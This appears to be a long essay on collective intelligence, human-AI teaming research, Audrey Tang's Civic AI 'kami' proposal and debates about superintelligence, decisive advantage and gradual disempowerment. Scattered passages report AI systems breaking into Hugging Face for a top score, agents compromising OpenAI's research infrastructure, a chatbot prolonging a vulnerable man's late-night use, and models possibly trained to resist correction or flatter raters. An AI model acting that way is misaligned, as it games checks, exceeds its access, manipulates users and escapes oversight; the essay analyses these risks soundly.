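Mulgan's *Big Mind* (2017) divides collective thought into observation, analysis, prediction, memory, creativity and judgement. It argues that health care and transport would work much better if someone connected the systems that perform these functions into what Mulgan called a "collective assembly". In an extract published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he blamed a high proportion of failures on imbalance between the functions. For example, a health service might collect new data every hour but keep no record of which reforms had failed. In Mulgan's terms, Climate CoLab had plenty of creativity but little connection to anyone who could act on its judgements. Tokyo's broad listening was good at observation and left the judgement to officials.

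Mulgan also thought groups do worse when their members guard secrets, narrow the options too early or pay more attention to who is speaking than to the argument. He was less optimistic about crowds than his book's title suggests, writing for Nesta that they can be foolish and biased, that members with conflicting interests may deceive one another, and that intelligent machines may quickly overtake people's skills. His list is more useful as a checklist than as a theory because it does not predict how much a group would gain from, say, a better memory.

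Nesta still has a Centre for Collective Intelligence Design, whose work now resembles that of the Collective Intelligence Project. The centre publishes a playbook for organisers and runs a deliberation platform called Zeitgeist. With the British government's Incubator for AI, it developed a test of how much the public trusts particular AI tools in public services. For the Electoral Commission, it has also consulted the public about political party funding.

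### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris, Malone and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. A single underlying score, the "c factor", accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the results, within the usual range for individual intelligence tests. It also predicted how well a group then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence.

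A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a similar factor, but its link with a later task was weaker this time. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports a correlation of 0.28 between the c factor and an architectural design task, so the factor explained about 8 per cent of the differences between groups on that task.

Woolley and colleagues found that groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, mainly because women scored higher on the eyes test. This was encouraging for designers of discussion software, because a program can easily give everyone a turn, while making people cleverer is hard.

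The main objection is that smart groups may simply be groups of smart people. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 106 small groups in Britain and India and concluded that members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ. Credé and Howardson reanalysed data from six samples and denied that the data showed a general factor of group intelligence at all. Credé argued that leadership, communication and decision-making skills matter separately, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017). Woolley and Malone defended their position in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

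Two large reviews followed in 2021 and reached different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The researchers found strong support for a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. Woolley and Malone were co-authors, and all 22 studies came from their team. About half of the studies were unpublished.

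*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found that Woolley and her associates had reproduced the c factor in every attempt, but that every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. The c factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, compared with 0.06 for members' average IQ. The IQ figure came from only five samples, though, and three older reviews had put the correlation between IQ and group performance at 0.28. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

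Woolley's team has since moved somewhat towards a more complicated view. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. The independent test in *High-performing teams* favoured two factors, but it had only 29 groups. Groups that do well at one puzzle probably tend to do well at others, but it is still unsettled how much of this comes from the members' own ability.

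How well a group solves puzzles is also an imperfect guide to how well it handles political questions. Rowe and colleagues cite a review by Graf-Drasch and others that found a single factor for well-structured tasks such as logic and arithmetic, but several factors for tasks that involve conflict, mixed motives and planning. Deciding what to do about Uber was a task of the second kind.

### Augmentation and synergy

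These studies were about groups of people. For groups that combine people and AI, researchers distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the combination has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last two columns are in percentage points.

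| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person (augmentation) | Gain over the better of the two (synergy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

For the hotel reviews, people would have done better to copy the AI every time, but a study that left out the middle column would count both results as successes.

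Both combinations had room to improve. If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would both misjudge about 12 per cent of the reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5 per cent of the birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always knew which to believe would then score about 88 per cent on reviews and 95 per cent on birds. People came close to this limit on birds but fell far short on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

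Their wider results fit this explanation. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations to compare different tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of person or AI |
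|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Creative work may have gone better because it is easier to divide between a person and a machine. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the machine. In most of the decision tasks, however, the AI and the person each worked out a complete answer, and the person made the final decision.

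The last two rows give reason to doubt that partnership will survive as AI improves. Whenever a model overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the row with gains to the row with losses, unless people also change how they work with the model.

### Newer models

Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would produce more synergy, particularly in creative work. Their later review of generative AI alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people without it, but only about 36 per cent of results from the stronger partner working alone.

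The first figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The second rests on 54 experiments and remains negative without the outliers, though it shrinks to −0.20. Results also varied greatly across experiments, so a particular hospital or ministry cannot rely on an average to decide what to do. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, which is needed to determine whether people improve on the AI's performance. The others can show only that AI helps people.

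*AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably has little evidence on the strongest models and agents of 2026, which are better at many tasks than those in the experiments. The pattern so far suggests that people who check and overrule these newer models will usually make the results less accurate.

### What people still add

For questions with a correct answer, the evidence does not show that people and machines together generally outperform machines alone. People do add accuracy when they have information the model lacks or can tell when it is wrong. The usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, makes poor use of this. More than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review worked this way, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. In the 2026 results, combinations that divided the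 work did better, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not prove the division was the cause.

Such divisions of labor also go out of date. Malone's example in 2019 was Foldit, a system in which people looked for new ways to fold protein molecules, which they did better than computers, and computers scored the results. Two years later, Siddarth and her co-authors praised AlphaFold for predicting protein shapes better than people could.

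Most of these experiments, however, differ from what Plurality's supporters propose. Someone judging whether a hotel review is fake has no private information about it, whereas a taxi driver in Taipei knows things about her job that a model can learn only if somebody asks her. This is a good reason to consult thousands of people, but it does not follow that they should also do the analysis.

Many political questions have no correct answer to measure against. An AI might predict how a new fare rule would affect drivers' incomes and passengers' waiting times, but it cannot calculate how a city should trade one off against the other. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values. In such cases people may be entitled to decide even if their involvement makes the forecasts slightly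 worse.

Malone's definition of a supermind does not require it to include people. He told Guszcza and Schwartz that a group of computers alone could also have collective intelligence. A fair test of Plurality's claim would therefore compare a network of people and machines with a network of only machines, not with a single chatbot.

His latest project, *AutoAnalysis*, is already close to a network of machines. AI agents screened 15,495 records, read the 2,403 that looked relevant and extracted the figures from the 420 they kept. A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong figures. The three researchers chose the question, wrote the rules for including a study, checked small samples themselves and took responsibility for the conclusions. Licklider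 proposed much the same division of labour in 1960.

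## Audrey Tang's proposal for many small, locally governed AIs

Now that software agents can do most of the analysis in a research project, who runs them matters more. Tang wants each community to run its own. Tang and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, have developed a framework called Civic AI. It combines Plurality with the ethics of care, according to the institute's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*. The framework's basic unit is the kami, an AI that serves one community or one body of knowledge and is not meant to expand.

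### What a kami is

In Japanese folk tradition, a kami is the spirit of a particular place, such as a river or a shrine. Tang also uses the word as an acronym for "Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence". In *Kami*, a talk to a Paris meeting on the knowledge commons, Tang (2026) describes this kind of AI as bounded (trained for one purpose), local, open to inspection by the people it serves, and retirable.

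*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes a hypothetical kami for a county historical society, with knowledge of a century of deeds, land surveys and local newspapers. The society would cap the kami's computing power and reach, and the kami would shut down on a set date unless the community renewed it.

Software does not naturally keep to its own domain the way a river spirit leaves the forest alone. Civic AI, the project's website, acknowledges that builders have to engineer the limits, and that caps and timers restrict a system only while it runs. Training may already have rewarded the model for persisting or resisting correction, so communities would also need a say in the feedback that shapes it before release.

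### Care instead of a maximum

Care ethics starts from relationships between people who depend on one another. Carol Gilligan founded it, and the political theorist Joan Tronto applied it to government. Tang's *Plurality and 6pack care* (2025), the notes for a talk at Google DeepMind, summarises Tronto's argument that care came to seem unimportant because people drew boundaries between morality and politics, and between public and private life. Tang thinks engineers repeat this mistake when they treat AI safety as purely technical.

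Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. She later added a fifth, "caring with", in which a whole society arranges care on just and equal terms. She also warned that people can distort care, and therefore held that it needs democratic institutions that already guarantee people's rights. As an example of this distortion, Tang cites colonialism, whose defenders spoke of caring for those they ruled.

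Tang contrasts care with maximising a single measure, since each new measure has its own side effect. In her example, reported in BusinessNext's *數位關鍵字247.人工智慧變「仁工智慧」！唐鳳用關懷六力馴服失控的 AI* (2026), engineers set recommendation software to maximise interaction, and it learned that quarrels keep people interacting. If they penalise quarrels instead, it shows people only posts they agree with, which looks peaceful but divides society further.

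She thinks rules do no better, because an AI that acts thousands of times faster than people can exploit the gap between a rule's wording and its purpose before anyone corrects it. A good carer pays attention to a particular person and adjusts when that person's needs change.

Tang's proposal still relies on some measurement. In a podcast transcript on SayIt (2025), a public archive of speeches, she said that if builders must optimise something, it should be "civic muscle", people's ability to act together and shape decisions that affect them. She also proposed that participants rate the health of the process as it happens, so that an AI could game the rating only by becoming more aligned with them. This is too hopeful, because an AI can also raise its ratings by flattering people.

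### The six parts

Tang and Green's "6-Pack of Care" turns Tronto's five phases of care into requirements for AI builders and adds a sixth. Their website illustrates the first part with an imaginary chatbot that helps flood victims apply for emergency cash, and the same example can illustrate the other five.

1. Attentiveness: builders find out what the people closest to the problem know. The chatbot accepts voice notes and texts, keeps each message in its original language beside a translation, and records that renters and homeowners need different proofs. Contributors can see how the city used their words and object if it misunderstood them.
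2. Responsibility: an "engagement contract" names who answers for the system, how quickly, and what happens if they fail. The chatbot's supplier would set money aside before launch and pay it out automatically if it broke the contract.
3. Competence: builders show that the system works before it can do much damage. They first run it without letting it act, then try it on a few cases, with a way to undo mistakes. It records the sources of its answers and has access only to what it needs. Tang regards a security failure as a moral failure by the people who built or deployed it.
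4. Responsiveness: flood victims can appeal, and they can write tests that pause the chatbot if it fails them. Builders also check whether people who lost a decision still accept the process as fair. A kami should be ready to retire once people can manage without it.
5. Solidarity: people can take their data and contacts to another provider, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. Providers then have to compete on service. A registry would show that a real person stands behind an AI agent without revealing who it is.
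6. Symbiosis: the chatbot has a spending cap, an end date and an agreement not to expand. It could not gradually become the city's welfare office without fresh democratic approval.

In its FAQ, Civic AI responds to the obvious objection that all this takes too long. It proposes that citizens deliberate slowly about the system's limits, and that the system act at machine speed within them. This works well for decisions that people can foresee, but the response to a new kind of harm still has to wait for citizens to deliberate.

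The proposal also leaves unclear who would settle conflicts between communities. Suppose one kami advises farmers to take more water from a river, while another advises the town downstream to stop them. In replies to readers of her DeepMind talk, Tang said that people should solve problems locally where they can and escalate them through shared rules where they can't. A larger system could bring the parties together temporarily but would have no permanent authority over them. That would help if both sides wanted an agreement, but if the farmers refused, somebody would need the power to stop them from taking the water.

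One reader proposed a harder case, a community whose AI has persuaded all its members to value cruelty. He asked whether other AIs could intervene or cut off its supplies, and whether the cruel community could then do the same to them. Civic AI puts basic rights before local preferences, but someone has to enforce those rights, and the right to leave means little if the community won't let anyone out. The project leaves open who decides what counts as "local" and who has authority to escalate. For now, courts and governments would have to fill these roles, so a network of kami supplements the state more than it replaces it. The description of Tang's November 2026 talk at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, still raises the question of whether shared norms should be "held in code or upheld by people".

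### A kami for Tang's father

The clearest working example is small and involves Tang's father. According to BusinessNext, he was unwell early in 2026 and often talked to ChatGPT past midnight. The more vulnerable he seemed, the longer it kept the conversation going. He and the chatbot came to share a private language, and it gave him advice with no scientific basis. A veteran journalist, he eventually asked who benefited, and the answer was a company that hoped to raise his monthly subscription from 600 Taiwan dollars to 6,000.

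Tang set up a kami on a clean Mac mini and used the Civic AI framework as the file that defines its character. She gave it the opposite goal, which was to use every conversation to make her father less dependent on screens and bring him back to the people around him. She says he felt much calmer after two or three months.

The machine is local, has a narrow purpose and makes no money from keeping him talking. But this is one man's experience as reported by his child, and he might have felt better anyway. Software designed to reduce dependence can also do it badly, for example by refusing to discuss a worrying symptom at two in the morning. Someone in a family can notice this and change the instructions the next day, but a city with a million users would need the contracts and appeals in the 6-Pack to do the same.

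Tang also runs a kami for herself. Its memory, list of sources and house rules stay on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM, and she can replace the model the kami uses. One rule is "No source, no sentence." She told MIT Solve that when she wakes at night with an idea, she gives it to the kami and goes back to sleep while the kami works on it.

Some of the public parts of the plan exist too. Taiwan requires real names behind social media advertisements, and a Utah law requires platforms to let users move their contacts. Tang says assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different AI constitutions in 2023. This is similar to the idea behind the Collective Intelligence Project's Community Models. But the registry of AI agents is still a proposal, and so is a town's kami with a full engagement contract, money set aside and an agreement not to expand.

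The "Scientist Kami" in Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* would have a core that predicts what is true without pursuing goals, an idea from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Engineers would label its training text to separate "X is true" from "someone wrote X". Separate modules would do specialised jobs, and people would authorise each tool and action. *Inside the Kami* acknowledges that the same truthful machine could serve a democracy, a monopoly or an authoritarian state.

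Tang has become more careful about the evidence from Taiwan. At Oxford in March 2026, she attributed a 94 per cent fall in scam advertisements that impersonate people to giving citizens a voice. In July, speaking online to the Paris meeting, she attributed it to the law, the reporting system, software that scans advertisements and enforcement by platforms. She also reported that support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points during the 2024 assembly, to 55.6 per cent. That drop is much better evidence that people reconsidered than the large majorities for fines and platform responsibility, which hardly changed.

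In August, at an event recorded in SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), Tang corrected the popular story that Taiwan settled its Uber dispute in three weeks. She said it took about three years to turn the points of agreement into rules. Civic AI's answers still give the three-week version.

### Reverse alignment

Alignment usually means making AI do what people want. In "reverse alignment", institutions change as well. Tang has used the term loosely for making society more distributed, like the internet. The August event gave it a more practical meaning, which is to redesign institutions, procedures and AI infrastructure so that people can still do five things:

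- Understand: a version number always refers to the same model, and outsiders can rerun it with the same input and get the same result. Tang complains that a company can now weaken a model without changing its number.
- Question: any user can raise an alarm, as workers can on Japanese production lines, where one pull of a cord slows the line and a second stops it.
- Modify: a community can write a constitution and see a model running on it, preferably within eight hours.
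- Repair: the developer fixes a reported harm by a deadline, and records which rule changed and which version contains the fix.
- Exit: customers get the model and the software that steers it from different companies, so they can replace either one.

The rule about exit comes from an idea at Taiwan's digital ministry that no supplier should win contracts for two adjacent layers of a system. Each company wants to be able to prove that the other is at fault when something fails, so both keep good records. Products from two companies may work together less smoothly than one company's matched products, but a government can test that before it buys.

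Tang doesn't think it is enough for a person to approve each decision, because an AI learns what its supervisor likes to see, and eventually the supervisor approves everything. She forbids her own AI to use the word "I" and has it write one-page reports that she can share with colleagues, so that she doesn't have to weigh its advice alone.

### Small models with large parents

Replacing a supplier is harder at the bottom layer, where only a few companies can afford to train a large model. Tibetans in Dharamsala, the Dalai Lama's home in India, already use small models for translation, fact-checking and recognising his speech. Supporters elsewhere donate computing time, but the models are based on Google's Gemma. The model that translated Tang's August talk came from Thomson Reuters, which had adapted Snowdon, a British model made by retraining Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

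Tang jokes that Qwen has "original sin" because it was trained on so much official Chinese writing. Snowdon's developers retrained Qwen on a constitution based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Tang grants that this does not fully fix the problem, but retraining takes far less computing power than training a new model from scratch, and a community can keep its own copy forever.

Schneider is more doubtful in *Constitutional agents for online governance*. He argues that the dominant models carry biases from their data and design, and says that after long experience with local models, he had not trusted them with governance. Reading Anthropic's constitution for Claude began to shift his view.

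A local copy protects a community from price rises, snooping and sudden changes, but it still contains some of what the original developer put in. The retrained Qwen could answer questions about human rights well and still have a hidden fault. Civic AI compares thousands of kami to a diverse ecosystem that no single disease can destroy. But if most of them descend from three or four models, a fault in one of those models could affect every kami built on it.

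### Extinction and slowing down

A Japanese television programme asked Tang in September 2026 whether AI would lead to human extinction. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), she gives no probability and says that irreversible harm alone would be serious enough. If an AI destroyed the systems used for video calls and shared documents, for example, countries could not coordinate in the next pandemic, and the virus might do dozens of times more harm.

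Tang called the growth of AI's abilities good in itself and said that not everything needs to slow down. She compared AI to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. She said that translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, but that computing power for systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should be redirected to safe uses. She worries more about a large model training a still larger and less transparent successor than about one training a small model.

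This amounts to a slowdown at the frontier, where companies spend the most. Someone would have to decide which uses are safe and check what happens in data centres around the world. Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve this kind of problem.

Tang would test models for biological and cyber dangers before release, and let people learn by trial and error where they can undo the harm. She opposes a ban on open-weight models because she thinks society can recover from a flood of disinformation but not from a concentration of power in three companies. But releasing a dangerous model's weights is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies.

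Her criticism of Bostrom is weaker. In Tokyo in July, according to SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), she said he had imagined AI as a maximiser of scores, whereas real AI grew out of the "love" that people put into Wikipedia and shared code. But she then described AI systems that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a top score. That example is much closer to Bostrom's fear than to her account of AI's origins. She also mentioned "Pacing the Frontier", a statement requesting American government support for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. She read it as a call to stop training AI as slaves, though the sentence she quoted is only about pace. She and Bostrom agree on some dangers, and both signed a 2026 *Science* paper, listed among Civic AI's publications, on how swarms of AI agents could fake public agreement.

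Readers of the DeepMind talk questioned Tang about more powerful AI. One thought Civic AI assumed that AI was already mostly aligned. Tang replied that it deals with "horizontal" alignment, keeping many loyal AIs from causing conflict, and complements "vertical" work on making each one loyal. Another argued that limits are unstable because a group that removes them from its AI gains a huge advantage over everyone who keeps them. Tang called this the central point of disagreement and accepted that the argument holds where attack is easier than defence. She proposes prioritising defensive technology until cooperation becomes the stronger strategy. Governments could also help bounded systems compete by buying only AI that outsiders can audit and that works with other suppliers' products.

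Civic AI calls its framework "partial protection" against an unbounded superintelligence. It also argues that such a machine is an incoherent goal, because care is always for someone or something in particular. This may be a good reason not to want a superintelligence, but it would not prevent anyone from building one.

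## Would a plural future survive very capable AI?

Critics who share Plurality's aims can still doubt that those aims would survive a superintelligence, which companies are trying to build regardless of Tang's view of the goal. One AI developer might get too far ahead for others to catch up. Competition might push people out of decisions even if nobody seizes power, and some inventions might be too dangerous without a single authority to forbid them. Critics also point out that a few firms already own most of the computers used for AI, and that the public might decide badly if it did get a say. Several of these claims are factual, and by late 2026 there was evidence on some of them.

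### A lead that nobody can close

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to improve AI, and progress speeds up so much that the leading project reaches superintelligence well before the next one.
2. The followers cannot close the gap by copying, spying or hiring away staff.
3. Greater intelligence gives the leader power over its rivals, for example through better weapons, hacking or persuasion.
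4. The leader uses this power to stop them.

Whether a plural future would survive depends mostly on how quickly AI becomes very capable. In past technology races, the loser was usually months or years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought one project would probably get there first and dominate if the final jump to superintelligence took days or weeks, but that several would get there at about the same time if it took decades.

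A small head start can become a large lead in ability. Suppose a laboratory's research speed doubles each time it completes a year's progress at the original pace, so successive steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. A follower takes the same steps four months later. The table measures progress in months of work at the original pace.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
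|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 18 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 21 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| 22.5 | 48 | 26 | 22 |

Buterin makes the same point about growth in general. If everyone grows at a roughly steady pace, small differences stay small, but if growth keeps accelerating, one entity tends to overtake all the others.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic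 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that study, thinks the doubling implies a much larger change in researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model's ability depends on both computing power and methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, Cotra estimates a factor of about ten. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence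 within a year.

Three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to run more experiments as its researchers got faster. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so tripling both inputs triples progress, but tripling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.8. He estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing power is counted.

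The other leading laboratories report uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its progress.

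AI is still weak at inventing new training techniques, the part of research that matters most for a runaway lead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

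The followers are also fairly close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder to train for.

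Both comparisons leave out the companies' unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that these are stronger than the public ones. Unreleased models also make it hard to measure how far apart Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 suggests that some of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from gaining on its rivals rather than from the whole field moving twice as fast.

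Nobody has yet observed an AI developer turn its lead into power over its rivals. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Bostrom discussed this case and thought a superintelligent machine might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government does. In the example above, the leader would have four months to act before the follower reached the same level, which might be enough to sabotage a rival's computers but is very little time to build an army.

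Buterin thinks Plurality's tools could prevent such a lead from becoming permanent. Whoever builds something very powerful would own only part of it, and quadratic funding would direct more money to goods that everyone can use. Technology could then grow explosively without wealth and power doing the same. But a government can impose shared ownership only before a company gains a decisive advantage, while the company still needs the country's courts, customers and electricity.

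### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no laboratory got far ahead of the others. Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen through ordinary incentives, without hostile machines or any single breakthrough. In their account, institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions that keep people involved will lose to those that don't.

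Laws and elections might not correct the drift, because the systems affect one another. A state that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some oil states. Companies that no longer need workers can also spend their profits influencing laws and public opinion.

This problem is harder for Plurality than Bostrom's problem is, because Plurality proposes more of the slow participation that competition would remove. A city might spend two months consulting drivers and passengers about a fare rule. A company whose agents change its prices every minute could find a way around the rule before the consultation ended.

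OpenAI is an early example of how people's role changes. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue, and intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company therefore still has a practical reason to keep people involved. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished unaided doubled between March and October, according to OpenAI's later figures. Once an AI is better than a person at a task, the person's corrections usually make the results worse, as Malone's team found, and a firm under pressure will stop asking for them.

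Legal rights can still give people political power, and so protect them, when the economy doesn't need their work. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians are afraid of offending them because they vote. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and whose labour the state does need.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the assumption that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. Mass unemployment would leave AI companies with fewer paying customers, and a failing state might not keep the power stations running. Such a crisis could halt this loss of influence, but it would be a terrible way to regain control.

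Kulveit and his colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They want regulation, international coordination, limits on how fast AI gains influence, and ways to strengthen people's influence. Plurality's voting rules and consultations could help with the last, but only if competitors face the same requirements. For example, a bank that lets customers appeal to a person has higher costs and can lose business to its rivals, unless the law requires every bank to do the same.

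Companies can slow down voluntarily for a while. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models after agents had compromised its research infrastructure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules. His call for mandatory rules suggests he may doubt that voluntary restraint would last.

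### Dangers that may need a single authority

One country's rules do not bind companies elsewhere. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) explains why this might be disastrous by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which both help and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

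Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and electricity. Among billions of people, a few would use it, so only extremely effective policing could protect everyone else. In another example, a state that strikes first can destroy its rival without fear of retaliation, and preventing that requires effective global governance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it.

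Spreading a dangerous technology among more people increases the risk that one of them will cause a catastrophe. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, the annual risk is about 5 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with a hundred. Plurality spreads power to protect people from a tyrant, but doing so would also increase this risk.

Whether the urn contains a black ball is a factual question that nobody can answer in advance. Computer security already provides a milder example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. They can respond by shipping fixes sooner, so the damage is not irreversible.

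Preventing one kind of danger requires authority only over that danger, much less than a singleton would have. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for substitutes. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme.

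Treaties work best on things that only a few visible factories make, such as advanced AI chips, and less well on a dangerous program that fits on a laptop. Ostrom's principles of polycentric governance have a similar limit. They include penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. Such penalties work well in an irrigation system, where the community survives the first offence, but may not work when the first offence could be catastrophic.

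A treaty on AI would probably have to cover computing power in general. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. Tadepalli thinks his findings support rules restricting computing power for research, since more of it directly speeds up AI progress.

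If treaties prove too weak, the single authority could still be democratic. A world republic might keep the power to forbid a few technologies and leave nearly everything else to local communities. But it would need the strength to enforce those bans anywhere on earth, and a later government might abuse that strength. Elections make abuse less likely, but they have not always prevented it in nation states.

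### Defence before attack

Buterin's alternative is "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which he proposed in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. He wants society to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and move more slowly on those that help attackers. Good ventilation and ultraviolet lamps, for example, make it harder for any airborne virus to spread, whoever made it. Better encryption and safer software similarly protect computers. If everyone is hard to attack, a world of many independent communities needs less policing. Buterin cites Switzerland, whose mountains have helped small self-governing communities resist invaders.

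This is the best answer to Bostrom from an ally of Plurality, because it changes the conditions that make a single authority seem necessary. It depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Air filters could do a lot against a new virus, but nothing comparable protects a city from a homemade nuclear bomb. In computer security the same AI can help both sides, and the Firefox attacks worked because the attacker could act before users received the fix. Faster updates and funding for defensive research would help.

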